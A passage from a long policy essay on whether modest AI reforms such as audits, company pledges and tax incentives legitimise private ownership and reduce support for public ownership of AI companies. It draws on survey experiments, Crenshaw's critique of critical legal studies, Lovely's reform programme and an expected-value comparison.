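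Radical groups that used alarming tactics lost support in both experiments. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, six other experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' causes. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two studies that used invented newspaper articles about protests. In a study of 485 people about catering at a British university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In a study of 455 people about fracking in the United States, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

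Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design may have favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see. If weeks had passed, people might have remembered only that some of the movement's members threw stones.

A test of premise 4 would have people read about a moderate group first and then judge a radical one. Simpson and colleagues always presented the moderate group second, so their results don't show whether a respectable campaign for audits would make a campaign for common ownership look extreme. The same contrast effect suggests it might.

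### What this suggests about AI companies' pledges

Some recent surveys about AI cover related questions but do not show whether modest reforms reduce support for larger ones. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for governments over companies was only about a quarter as large, and they had no clear preference between the two when the plans concerned AI in the workplace.

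Lundgren and Tallberg measured what people prefer. They didn't tell anyone about a company pledge, real or imaginary, so they didn't measure how a pledge changes those preferences. But their results do bear on premise 4, because people who trusted technology companies were not significantly more or less likely to support regulating AI. If approval of companies strongly reduced support for regulation, the people who trusted them most should have supported it less. This finding is only correlational, but it agrees with the Coca-Cola experiment.

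*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers critics slightly stronger evidence. It found that people who trust the government tend to support both weaker and stronger AI regulation, and that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. A pledge that made people trust AI systems more might therefore reduce that support more than one that only made them like the company. This is a correlation too, and people who already opposed regulation may find AI easier to trust.

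*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which 768 members of the public imagined working for a technology company whose largest AI model they had come to believe was capable of experience. People who learned that the company had safeguards against painful experiences answered much like those who learned nothing about safeguards, while people who learned that it had none answered very differently. Perhaps the public already assumes that a company takes precautions, in which case announcing them adds little. The researchers didn't ask these participants whether they wanted a law.

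Malhotra and colleagues' finding about breadth comes from environmental experiments. If it also applies to AI, a promise by the whole industry should reduce demand for strict laws more than separate promises by OpenAI or Anthropic do. The White House Accord, with its six signatories and voluntary terms, looks a lot like the broad, shallow programme in the pollution example, though it isn't quite industry-wide because Microsoft and the Chinese developers didn't sign. By the same reasoning, a well-known company that refused to join such a pledge and called it too weak would help sustain demand for a law.

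The effect on ordinary voters would probably be small, given what Kim and colleagues found when they repeated the test. It could be even smaller for AI than for insecticides, because people hear about AI constantly and many have already made up their minds. The effect on legislators and their staff might be larger. A senator deciding whether to spend months on an audit bill may well doubt that it is needed if the companies have already promised to hire auditors. The senator could also conclude that the companies can hardly call audits unworkable after agreeing to them. Malhotra and colleagues' results for officials suggest that the first reaction is more likely when the promise is modest and the proposed law is severe.

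### From stricter rules to different owners

Every stronger measure in these experiments was itself a reform. Insecticide bans, bottle deposits and carbon taxes all leave companies in private hands, and none of the researchers asked participants whether private ownership was legitimate.

As the retirement nudge showed, a modest policy crowded out a costly one only when both dealt with the same problem. So whether an AI audit law would reduce support for public ownership may depend on why people want it. Someone who thinks private companies take too many risks might see strong audits as a substitute. Someone who wants a share of the profits would have little reason to, because audits don't distribute profits. A 5% public stake might satisfy the second person but leave the first as worried as before. No experiment described here tested this, but researchers could use the same methods to do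 so, telling people about an audit law or a small public stake and then asking whether they support full public ownership and why.

Even a large fall in support might not make structural change much less likely. If the survey Stanciuc reported is right, most Americans already want AI companies to hand over half their stock, but the companies have not done so. Organised groups and officials probably matter more than a shift of a few points in public opinion. Kim and colleagues say their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators or divert activists from campaigning for laws. Malhotra and colleagues did test activists, but only on environmental regulation.

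These experiments also mostly measured what people thought within a single survey, soon after they had read a short text. That can't detect changes that could take decades, which are what the legitimation objection is about. After years of company pledges, people might gradually forget that anyone else could own the technology, or they might come to expect more control over it after living with audit laws for years.

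## Why reform advocates go on proposing reforms

Reformers and their critics have to act without knowing how far an AI audit law would reduce support for public ownership. Reformers mostly dispute premise 5, that structural change is attainable and would bring enough benefit to outweigh the gains from reform. They make several arguments, and critics have a serious reply to each.

### People harmed now

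The simplest argument for reform is that people whom AI harms today shouldn't have to wait for a different economy. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) points to health care and war, where exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use AI before it is ready. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) mentions chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. A legislature could pass a law this year requiring companies to test for this. Anyone who opposes such a law because it makes private AI look acceptable is putting other people's children at risk for the sake of a political strategy.

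Critics can reply that if a reform postpones public ownership, people will also be harmed during the extra years, and they didn't agree to this either.

Suppose private AI companies cause 150 deaths a year that public ownership would prevent, and a safety law would cut this to 50. Suppose also that public ownership would arrive in 20 years without the law, so 3,000 people would die in the meantime. With the law, 2,000 would die if it doubled the wait to 40 years, and 4,000 would die if it extended the wait to 80. On these invented figures, the law increases total deaths only if it more than triples the wait.

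The critics' reply could be right, but the harm from delaying public ownership is harder to estimate than the number of deaths a safety law would prevent. Researchers can roughly estimate those deaths, but they can't predict when public ownership would come, with or without the law.

### Crenshaw and the critical legal scholars

American law professors had a similar dispute about race in the 1980s. Members of a left-wing movement called critical legal studies argued that civil rights laws had helped to legitimise the inequality they were supposed to end. Alan Freeman thought the laws offered visible progress without disturbing the class structure. Mark Tushnet thought campaigners would do better to demand food and shelter as needs than as rights.

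In *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1988) accepted much of this. She agreed that legal equality had made the remaining inequality look fair. Once the "White Only" signs were gone, white Americans could blame Black poverty on individual failure, and the success of some Black professionals seemed to confirm that anyone could get ahead. In 1986, more than 20 years after the Civil Rights Act, 31% of Black Americans were poor, compared with 11% of white Americans.

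But Crenshaw thought the critics had overlooked how few choices Black Americans had. Under segregation, merely claiming a right was a radical act, and it helped to build the movement. It also exposed a contradiction between what the United States promised its citizens and how it treated Black people. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that Black pupils could attend a formerly white school. Crenshaw argued that Eisenhower acted because the legal conflict had become a crisis of federal power, and that protesters' demands for an equal education wouldn't have been enough on their own.

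On this account, the government's need to look legitimate helped the protesters. Crenshaw concluded that rights "may have legitimated racial inequality" but had also brought excluded people formal equality and helped their movement survive repression. She wanted Black Americans to find strategies that would "minimize the costs of liberal reform while maximizing its utility".

If she was right, a reform can be worth making even when premise 3 is true of it. An institution that wants people to think it legitimate also gives them something to hold it to. OpenAI's origins as a charity, for example, gave California's attorney general grounds to impose conditions on its restructuring.

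The parallel is weaker for ownership. Civil rights protesters could appeal to the Constitution's promise of equal protection, but American law contains no similar promise of public ownership of industry. Crenshaw drew on the social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who held that people can demand change only in ways that reflect the logic of the institution they are challenging. By that reasoning, campaigners will find it much easier to hold AI companies to their safety promises than to win common ownership, an outcome close to what Freeman feared.

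Crenshaw also answered Freeman's point that ending racial discrimination would leave the class structure intact. She said that a society could equalise incomes and still keep its racial hierarchy. Common ownership of AI wouldn't by itself stop a hiring system from rejecting Black applicants. This makes *V*, the extra value of structural change, smaller than it looks to someone who traces every harm to capitalism.

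### What refusing reform achieves

Crenshaw complained that the critical scholars had no better strategy to offer. Reformers make the same complaint about critics of AI reform, because withholding a reform doesn't itself bring structural change. If researchers stop proposing audits, the companies keep the same owners and operate without audits.

The alternatives have not done well so far. Dan McQuillan's book *Resisting AI* calls for popular assemblies outside existing institutions. A review of the book describes the recent record of such assemblies as "tragically meager". It adds that cooperative platforms have floundered against competitors with venture capital, and that big technology companies have often used volunteers' work for their own purposes. Armed revolt is no more promising. Crenshaw thought it would require too great a sacrifice from most oppressed people, and doubted that it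 would reinforce American ideology any less than reform did.

Critics can answer that people who refuse to work on reforms can still act in other ways. A researcher could spend a year helping data workers form a union instead of working on an ethics checklist. The alternatives may also be weak partly because reform has attracted most of the money and talent. If so, their failures are weak evidence of how they would do with more support.

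This answer depends on where the effort would otherwise go. If the researcher would have taken a job in advertising instead, working on the checklist took no effort away from the union.

### Organisation and expectations

A campaign for a modest law can give people experience to use in later campaigns. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy describes a coalition of more than 40 groups that her organisation, TechEquity, leads in California. Its labour, civil rights, consumer and privacy groups campaign together for safeguards on AI. A later campaign over ownership would need the same unions and lawyers, and it would help if they already trusted each other. AI companies' employees are organising too. In May 2026 Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, reported that Google DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionise for reasons other than higher pay.

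Winning a reform can also raise people's expectations. Once a regulator has blocked a dangerous model, voters may ask why the public shouldn't decide which models companies build.

But the organisation may not want to take the next step, or may not last long enough to do so. Bracy says her side's progress with the public has a lot to do with how badly the AI industry behaves. A reform that made the industry behave better would remove some of the anger she relies on, as critics predict. She also hopes to work with conservatives, and praises a conference whose organisers said it spanned "Bernie" to "Bannon" (Senator Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon). The participants agreed on a declaration about AI, but many of them would probably leave a coalition that called for common ownership.

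Crenshaw also feared that the end of segregation had made it harder for Black Americans to act together. Segregation had given them a common target because it affected them all, but its end helped some far more than others. A law that stopped hospitals from replacing nurses with AI but did nothing for call-centre workers could divide a coalition in the same way, because the nurses would have less reason to keep campaigning.

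### Dividing the work

Different groups can pursue reform and structural change, even if they disagree about what is wrong. One can draft an audit law while another campaigns for public ownership. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help fuel the movement against big technology companies. Crenshaw argued that insurgent groups ultimately benefit more moderate ones, using the Black Panthers and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as an example.

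Critics can point out that in this example the radicals help the moderates, whereas the legitimation objection is that moderates harm radicals. The NAACP outlasted the Panthers, and Crenshaw observed that groups that refuse to engage with an institution on its own terms are "routinely infiltrated, isolated, and destroyed". Officials can also adopt part of the moderates' programme and then treat the matter as closed. The two groups may also compete for the same donors, and Bracy already complains that left-wing groups working on AI have less money than those on the right or in AI safety.

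Dividing the work therefore ensures that somebody is campaigning for structural change, but it doesn't stop the reformers from making that campaign harder.

### Whether the objection proves too much

Reformers argue that the legitimation objection is too broad, because almost any improvement might stabilise the system in which it happens. Clean water, free schools and vaccines all made life under capitalism more bearable and may have helped it to last, but few people would withhold them to bring socialism closer.

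The objection that reforms legitimise capitalism would also count against the critics' own methods, such as strikes, because workers who win a strike are better paid and perhaps more content. The World Socialist Web Site already opposes the Sanders bill on similar grounds. If every partial gain is suspect, critics have no way to choose among the things people can do.

A critic can accept all this and still rank reforms by how much good they do and how much they protect the owners of AI companies. A hospital does an enormous amount of good and probably does little to protect those owners, while an advisory ethics board may do almost no good but help its company's image a lot. This ranking is sensible, but a critic who uses it can no longer apply the strong version of the objection as a general rule and has to compare the good and harm each reform does.

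### Lovely's "AI reform"

Some reforms ask for much more than an ethics board. Garrison Lovely sets out a programme he calls "AI reform" in his book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026. According to Jacobin, he divides the AI debate into worriers, who fear a catastrophe, accelerationists, who want to build faster, and critics, who think the technology is mostly hype. He adds a fourth camp, reformers, who hold that today's harms and possible future catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", namely competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

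The biggest change would be in who decides what AI companies may build. The companies say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lovely describes as a machine that can replace human labour in general, and at present their executives and investors decide whether to go ahead. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely argues that nobody should even pursue such machines without strong public support and a scientific consensus that they are safe.

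In *Arrêter l'IA ?*, a French translation of an article for the Guardian, Lovely (2026) says milder measures such as compulsory incident reports, independent audits and legal liability would help but fall short. He prefers a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. It would halt the development of the most advanced AI in the United States until the country had a federal regulator and safety rules, and would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence. Even this wouldn't satisfy him, because companies could still build AGI later.

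Lovely doesn't want to abolish AI. His campaign's website, AI Reform, calls deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) "incredibly powerful" but says the wrong people are using it for the wrong things.

A ban on AGI would still count as a reform here, since private owners would keep their companies and could sell other products for profit. But it would take away the goal set in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It would also bind every company in the country, so a careful company wouldn't lose out to domestic rivals. In Mathiesen's terms, the ban would be a negative reform, because it would remove something instead of improving it.

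Premise 3 doesn't fit Lovely's campaign well. He calls the race to build these machines "democratically illegitimate", so he isn't endorsing the companies running it. But if the campaign succeeded, people might feel safer about the private AI companies that remained.

Lovely's own experience supports the critics' point that reformers narrow their demands to get a hearing. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely (2026) recalls looking for proposals, such as building a "pause button", that wouldn't make influential people write him off as naive. He thought the only adequate answer was to stop, but he avoided saying so.

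The history of the Nuclear Freeze, an American campaign of the 1980s to halt the arms race, helped change his mind. He credits the campaign with turning President Reagan towards arms control. But the two superpowers never adopted the freeze, and each still had thousands of warheads after the treaties that followed. The campaigners made an ambitious demand and got a large reform of a different kind. Crenshaw cites a similar remark by Piven and Cloward, who thought poor Black southerners would probably still have got the vote if they had demanded land. A larger demand may therefore do reformers little harm, but it may not win them any more than a smaller one would.

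Lovely still accepts partial gains. When employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July, Lovely said it didn't go far enough but was "a welcome step".

### Weighing a reform against a lost chance

All these arguments concern the quantities introduced at the start: the good a reform does (*G*), the extra value of structural change (*V*), and the chance of that change without the reform (*p*) and with it (*q*). The reform is worth making if

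*G* > (*p* − *q*) × *V*

Suppose a reform does 10 units of good and lowers the chance of structural change from 5% to 3%. If structural change is worth 200 units, the hidden loss is 2% of 200, or 4, and the reform has a net benefit of 6. If structural change is worth 1,000 units, the loss is 20 and the reform does more harm than good. The benefit and the loss are equal when structural change is worth 500 units.

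| Case, with *G* = 10 | *p* | *q* | *V* | Hidden loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change is worth 200 | 5% | 3% | 200 | 4 | +6 |
| Change is worth 1,000 | 5% | 3% | 1,000 | 20 | −10 |
| Reform raises the chance | 5% | 7% | 1,000 | −20 | +30 |
| Change is a fairly good gamble | 5% | 3% | 250 | 5 | +5 |
| Change is a bad gamble | 5% | 3% | −250 | −5 | +15 |

In the third case, the reform builds organisations that make structural change more likely, so the loss becomes a gain. Someone who values structural change highly has more reason to support the reform than a moderate does. This is why Gorz's distinction between two kinds of reform matters so much to socialists.

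In the last two cases, structural change may turn out badly. For example, a government that took over the AI companies might use them to spy on its citizens. Suppose public ownership has a 70% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 1,500 units of harm. The average value of public ownership is then 700 minus 450, or 250, and the reform is again worth making. If the odds are even, the average is 500 minus 750, or −250, so making structural change less likely becomes one of the reform's benefits.

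Critics can object that the status quo is risky too. If private companies might cause a catastrophe that public ownership would prevent, that possibility belongs in *V* and could make it very large. But a safety reform might also prevent that catastrophe, which would raise *G*.

### What nobody can measure

Researchers can estimate *G* for some reforms, for example by comparing injuries before and after a safety law. They can't measure *p* or *q*, because nobody can rerun the AI industry's history without the reform, and the experiments on pledges and laws measure only short-term opinion. For most reforms, researchers can't be sure whether *q* is higher or lower than *p*.

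*V* is harder still, because it depends on both a forecast of how public ownership would work and a moral judgement about how much freedom, equality and safety are worth. Two people with the same forecast could reasonably give *V* very different values.

The formula still helps identify what people disagree about. A critic who puts *V* at 1,000 and a reformer who puts it at 200 could agree on every other number in the table yet reach opposite conclusions about an audit law. Arguing about how well audits work would not bring them closer, because they disagree about public ownership.

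Some people reject this kind of weighing altogether, partly because a large enough *V* can outweigh everything else. If structural change is worth a million units, a reform that lowers its chance by a thousandth of a percentage point reduces expected value by 10 units, which cancels the good done in the example. Nobody could detect so small an effect, so a critic could condemn almost any reform without evidence.

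Another reason is moral. Many philosophers think people have claims that others may not override for the sake of a greater total benefit. A doctor shouldn't withhold a patient's medicine in the hope that more deaths will discredit the health system, even if withholding it would do more good overall. On this view, a teenager at risk from a chatbot is entitled to protection now, regardless of how that affects the prospects of socialism.

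Revolutionaries raise a different objection. They say *p* depends partly on how many people join them, so it isn't settled before people decide what to do. If everyone stays away because the chance is only 5%, it will stay at 5% or fall. A reformer can accept this and reply that *p* also depends on many things no movement controls, such as wars, recessions and what other governments do.

It also matters who weighs a reform's costs and benefits. Crenshaw weighed them herself, but she thought the critical scholars had misjudged rights because they paid too little attention to people who had lived without them. A professor with a secure job may see little value in a law that stops employers from firing people on an algorithm's advice, but a warehouse worker whom the algorithm has already marked as slow would probably value it much more.

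## How researchers limit their recommendations

Crenshaw suspected academics of undervaluing reform, but Wang and colleagues worry that they themselves might overvalue it. They write that none of them is personally susceptible to some of AI's more insidious effects, and that this may make it easier for them than for others to write about small improvements. Their 2024 paper still recommends some, with several caveats meant to keep more radical changes possible.

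### What moves companies to spend on responsible AI

Between July and September 2023, Wang interviewed 16 people who worked or had worked at 13 companies. The companies ranged from firms with fewer than 100 employees to banks and manufacturers with more than 50,000. Ten of the participants were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. All of them had some control over their company's RAI priorities or knew how it set them. The researchers grouped what they heard into six themes:

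- External cues matter a great deal, especially bad publicity, which every participant mentioned. Six found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready.
- Regulation matters about as much. Companies fear fines, and they also fear weak lawsuits, because a court may make them hand over embarrassing documents.
- A company's funding and finances affect how much it can do. Participants had more resources for RAI when the economy was strong.
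- RAI wins support when staff can connect it with commercial success. For example, it can help a company stand out if it can't afford to compete on generative AI.
- Culture and individuals can make the difference. One chief executive took an interest after attending an academic conference on the subject.
- Companies adopt measures more readily when they take little effort. One participant's team tried to be "a steering wheel" and not "a gate".

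These are the beliefs of people who do the work, some of whom the researchers found through their own contacts. Nobody measured what the companies spent.

One finding supports part of the legitimation objection. Some companies do more than the law requires so that regulators will see no need for stricter rules. A participant expected that if companies didn't act voluntarily, they might face requirements that were harder to meet. An employee who uses this argument to win a bigger ethics budget is in effect promising managers that the work will help prevent a stricter law.

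Wang and colleagues make four recommendations:

- RAI experts should help journalists to expose empty ethics statements, without punishing companies for honest failures.
- Universities should teach future engineers and executives how difficult ethical problems are and how to work with specialists. Current courses may leave students overconfident.
- Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and ratings of companies' social performance could make ethical work more rewarding. The requirements would have to be strict enough to exclude insincere companies, and tax incentives might help.
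- Researchers should design tools that fit into companies' existing software, and should clarify which tools are legal. One participant's company, for instance, recorded pronouns because it couldn't lawfully use gender.

All four are reform proposals.

### What the caveats say

The researchers concede that their advice may be too accommodating to the world as it is, and "more of a patch than a treatment for the source problem". They don't endorse every option they offer. For example, they doubt that it is right to make fairness problems more "fun" so that engineers will work on them. Because radical change can take a long time, they still think the work is worth doing, "so long as it does not detract from such greater changes".

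They also disclose that two of them worked for a company in the RAI business. This was Arthur, where Wang was an intern when the research began. Such a company probably gains if others spend more on RAI, so readers have some reason to be cautious about advice on how to make them do so.

In a footnote, the researchers say they left out collective action and activism because no participant raised them, though they call them critical. But one participant did mention boycotts and grassroots campaigns that had changed companies' priorities. The footnote may refer only to activism by AI workers. The omission is also partly a result of the study's design. The researchers looked for people close to company decisions, and their guiding questions included how participants would pitch fairness to a chief executive but didn't mention unions or protests. The participants' silence is therefore weak evidence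 about whether collective action works, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven suggests that it sometimes does.

### Where the citations lead

Readers who want the "more radical changes" get four references. One is to Gorz, one is to Green's criticism of pretrial risk assessments, and the other two differ on how much has to change.

Hampton (2021), in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*, wants to end the harm that algorithms do to marginalised people by abolishing the systems of oppression behind it, including capitalism. Hampton quotes the writer Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house" as a reason to expect reform to fail. Wang and colleagues quote the same line as a limitation, after several pages describing the tools.

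Hampton also doubts two familiar reforms. Hampton thinks naming and shaming companies has its place but cannot transform power structures by itself, which is a reason not to rely heavily on journalists. Hiring a few more Black engineers may improve a company's reputation while changing little for those engineers or for the people its products harm. But Hampton does support some partial measures, such as participatory machine learning, in which affected communities help design systems, and calls it a small step in the right direction. Hampton also praises Appolition, an app that turned people's spare change into bail money, and calls for outright bans on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of citizens. Hampton says little about who would own AI companies if capitalism ended.

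Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, propose something much closer to reform. They argue that efforts at algorithmic fairness fail because they assume society already rewards merit. They want algorithms to direct resources to people society has deprived of them. Their main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. It was supposed to ignore gender, but it learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down applicants for things like a degree from a women's college. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. If that proved impossible, Davis and colleagues think companies should not use machine learning to choose employees.

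Amazon's shareholders would own just as much of the company after such a reform. Davis and colleagues themselves call their approach "critical algorithmic reform". Davis and Williams continue the case for repair and redress in a later book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026).

Someone who follows the references could therefore end up with a plan to reweight a hiring algorithm or a plan to replace capitalism. This makes it hard to apply the condition that reform must not "detract" from greater changes. For example, a tax break for private companies might delay the end of capitalism without affecting the hiring algorithm.

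Researchers who point to a radical option may still legitimise existing structures. *Racializing Algorithms*, a California Law Review article about criminal law, says the two usual responses to racial disparities are to adjust the algorithms or to abolish them, and argues that both legitimise the way race structures society.

### Leaving ownership out, or putting alternatives in

In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum reject the view that a company's sole aim should be to maximise shareholders' profits, but otherwise take no position on what the public interest is. They also don't assess whether the measures they survey are feasible or desirable within their political contexts.

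This is honest, and it stops anyone from citing the survey as proof that a measure is a good idea. But a survey also influences readers through what it includes. This one gives managers, workers and investors a section each, but mentions state-owned enterprises only briefly, as something governments might use in future. That makes private ownership the default without any argument for it. Rejecting profit as the sole aim doesn't change this, because a company can also serve its workers and customers and still belong to its investors.

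The three authors raise a question close to premise 4, whether measures taken now could make later forms of governance harder to adopt, and leave it to future research. This question is more useful than a general disclaimer because someone could try to answer it.

In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) recommend changing who owns and controls AI. Under the heading "Defending Future Alternatives", they recommend that communities should be able to revise or refuse technologies that conflict with their goals. They also want workers to own the AI tools they use, and governments to treat AI like a public utility. Most of the researchers work at Aarhus University in Denmark, and they draw on participatory design, which began in the 1970s when researchers and Scandinavian trade unions worked to give employees a say over computers at work.

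Elmqvist and colleagues don't expect companies to bring about systemic change voluntarily. They suggest that unions bargain over the design of AI systems, as some did over computers in the 1970s. They also cite EU data protection law, which requires organisations to seek the views of affected people before high-risk uses of their data, though only "where appropriate".

The researchers' recommendations include one about alternatives, but the word means something much smaller in their case studies. Farmers and quality inspectors had some influence over a product but none over who owned it. One case concerns a start-up that sells weather forecasts to farmers. The researchers count its decision to put a local farmer on its advisory board as an example of exploring future alternatives, although the start-up still owns the weather stations and the data from farmers' fields. In another case, inspectors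 at LEGO turned down augmented-reality glasses and steered the designers towards a screen built into the table, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods.

The researchers acknowledge both limits. They also largely set aside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, because they think the cost and scale of training one would be too great for any community. As a result, their most detailed advice doesn't cover companies such as OpenAI, where a change of ownership would matter most.

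Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, worries that participation can make AI look inevitable. Gautam adapts the term "AI realism" from the critic Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that there is no alternative to capitalism. Gautam cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, in which only ten let participants help set the AI's scope and purpose. Participants in the other projects could improve a system but had no say in whether it should exist. Gautam proposes that designers also explore solutions without AI. Researchers could take a similar approach to ownership by asking how a public body or a cooperative would deal with the problem each company reform addresses.

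### How well the devices work

| Device | Example | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to endorse | Wang and colleagues | Readers can't claim the authors support every option | The options still work as advice |
| Setting a condition | Wang and colleagues | Names the risk to larger changes | Gives no way to tell whether a reform meets it |
| Citing radical work | Wang and colleagues | Gives interested readers somewhere to go | The cited authors want different things |
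| Disclosing interests | Wang and colleagues | Readers can allow for bias | The advice stays the same |
| Narrowing the scope | *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | Avoids claims without evidence | Private ownership becomes the default |
| Recommending alternatives | Elmqvist and colleagues | The alternative stays on the list | It can shrink to a choice between designs |
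| Comparing with an outside option | Gautam | People have to consider the option each time | The comparison can become a formality |

Critics could argue that readers will use the strategies without heeding the caveats about capitalism. The layout of the paper by Wang and colleagues makes this easy. Its abstract offers strategies and "promising directions forward" but includes none of the caveats, and an appendix sorts the strategies by who can use them and how much effort they take. Someone could check whether the critics are right by counting how many papers that cite the study mention its caveats.

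The carbon tax experiments suggest that a caveat works better when researchers state how little the measure will do. Stating next to the tax incentive that investors would still decide what the company builds might therefore work better than making a general remark about capitalism several pages later.

The condition that a reform "does not detract" from greater changes is harder to fix. The researchers don't say whether a reform detracts by taking up activists' time, reducing public support or giving legislators an excuse to stop. Taken literally, the condition is also too strict, because a safety law that saved thousands of lives would fail it if the law made public ownership even slightly less likely. If the researchers mean only that a reform shouldn't detract very much, they need to say how much is acceptable.

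In their defence, researchers shouldn't recommend things they have no evidence for. Sixteen interviews about how companies set their responsible AI priorities contain almost no information about how public ownership would work, so a call for it at the end of the paper would have been little more than opinion. Critics who want better-supported radical recommendations need different studies, such as interviews with union organisers or the people who built Apertus.

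### Rewriting one recommendation

The suggestion of tax incentives is a good one to try the devices on, because it would spend public money on a particular kind of private company. Without any caveat, it might read: "Governments should give a tax incentive to public benefit corporations that meet strict requirements." The devices would change it as follows:

- Declining to endorse: "One option, which we do not necessarily support, is a tax incentive."
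- Setting a condition: "Governments should offer the incentive so long as it does not detract from greater changes."
- Citing radical work: "Other authors argue for replacing capitalism, and we encourage readers to consult them."
- Disclosing interests: "One of us works for a company that might qualify."
- Narrowing the scope: "We ask only whether the incentive would increase spending on RAI, and take no view on who should own AI companies."
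- Recommending alternatives: "Governments should also spend an equal sum on publicly owned AI."
- Comparing with an outside option: "Before adopting the incentive, governments should compare it with spending the same money on publicly owned AI."

A legislature could follow any of the first five versions and pass the same tax law as before. The last two would give it something else to do, although it could still adopt the tax incentive and ignore the rest. Writing the limits into the law would be more reliable.

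Suppose the incentive cuts the tax rate by two percentage points, so a company with $1 billion in taxable profit saves $20 million a year. If the incentive expired after five years, the companies would have to win a vote to keep the money, instead of their opponents having to win one to take it away. This protection is limited because the companies that benefit have a strong reason to lobby for an extension, while most other people have no strong reason to lobby against it. The US tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress kept extending it until making it permanent in 2015.

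The law could also include a short clause saying that it doesn't bar anything stricter. National laws sometimes override state laws on the same subject, and a company might argue in court that meeting the requirements for the incentive proves it was careful. The clause could rule out both. It would keep stricter rules and public ownership legally possible, but a busy legislator might still decide that the problem had already been dealt with.

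The hardest addition is a sign of crowding out, which the authors would have to choose before the law took effect. An independent body could run a survey experiment that tells only one of two groups about the incentive, then measures both groups' support for compulsory audits and for public ownership of AI companies. The incentive would end early if support for either measure was at least 5 percentage points lower in the group told about it. Where about half the public supports a measure, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 1,600 people in each group, which a national government could afford.

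A survey would miss slow changes in opinion and what happens in legislators' offices. The law could therefore also require companies that receive the incentive to publish what they tell legislators about AI bills. If they often cited their benefit status as a reason to reject stricter rules, that would be a second sign, though it wouldn't show that the argument persuaded anyone.

With these additions, the recommendation might read:

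> Governments could cut taxes for public benefit corporations that meet strict, independently checked requirements. Investors would still control these companies. The tax cut should end after five years unless the legislature renews it, and it should not prevent stricter rules or public ownership. It should end early if an independent survey finds that hearing about the tax cut lowers support for stricter rules or for public ownership by 5 points or more.

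This version is much harder to quote without its limits, and critics could check whether the authors were wrong. But the limits would probably reduce the good the reform does. A company that might lose the tax cut in five years, or sooner, has less reason to change its legal form and pay to meet the requirements. Someone who thinks structural change is very unlikely might reasonably leave the limits out.

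A government could also offer tax discounts for AI systems that a third party has certified or audited, whatever kind of company makes them, as Cihon, Schuett and Baum suggest. A worker cooperative could then claim the discount on the same terms as Anthropic, and the government wouldn't be using public money to endorse one form of investor-owned company.
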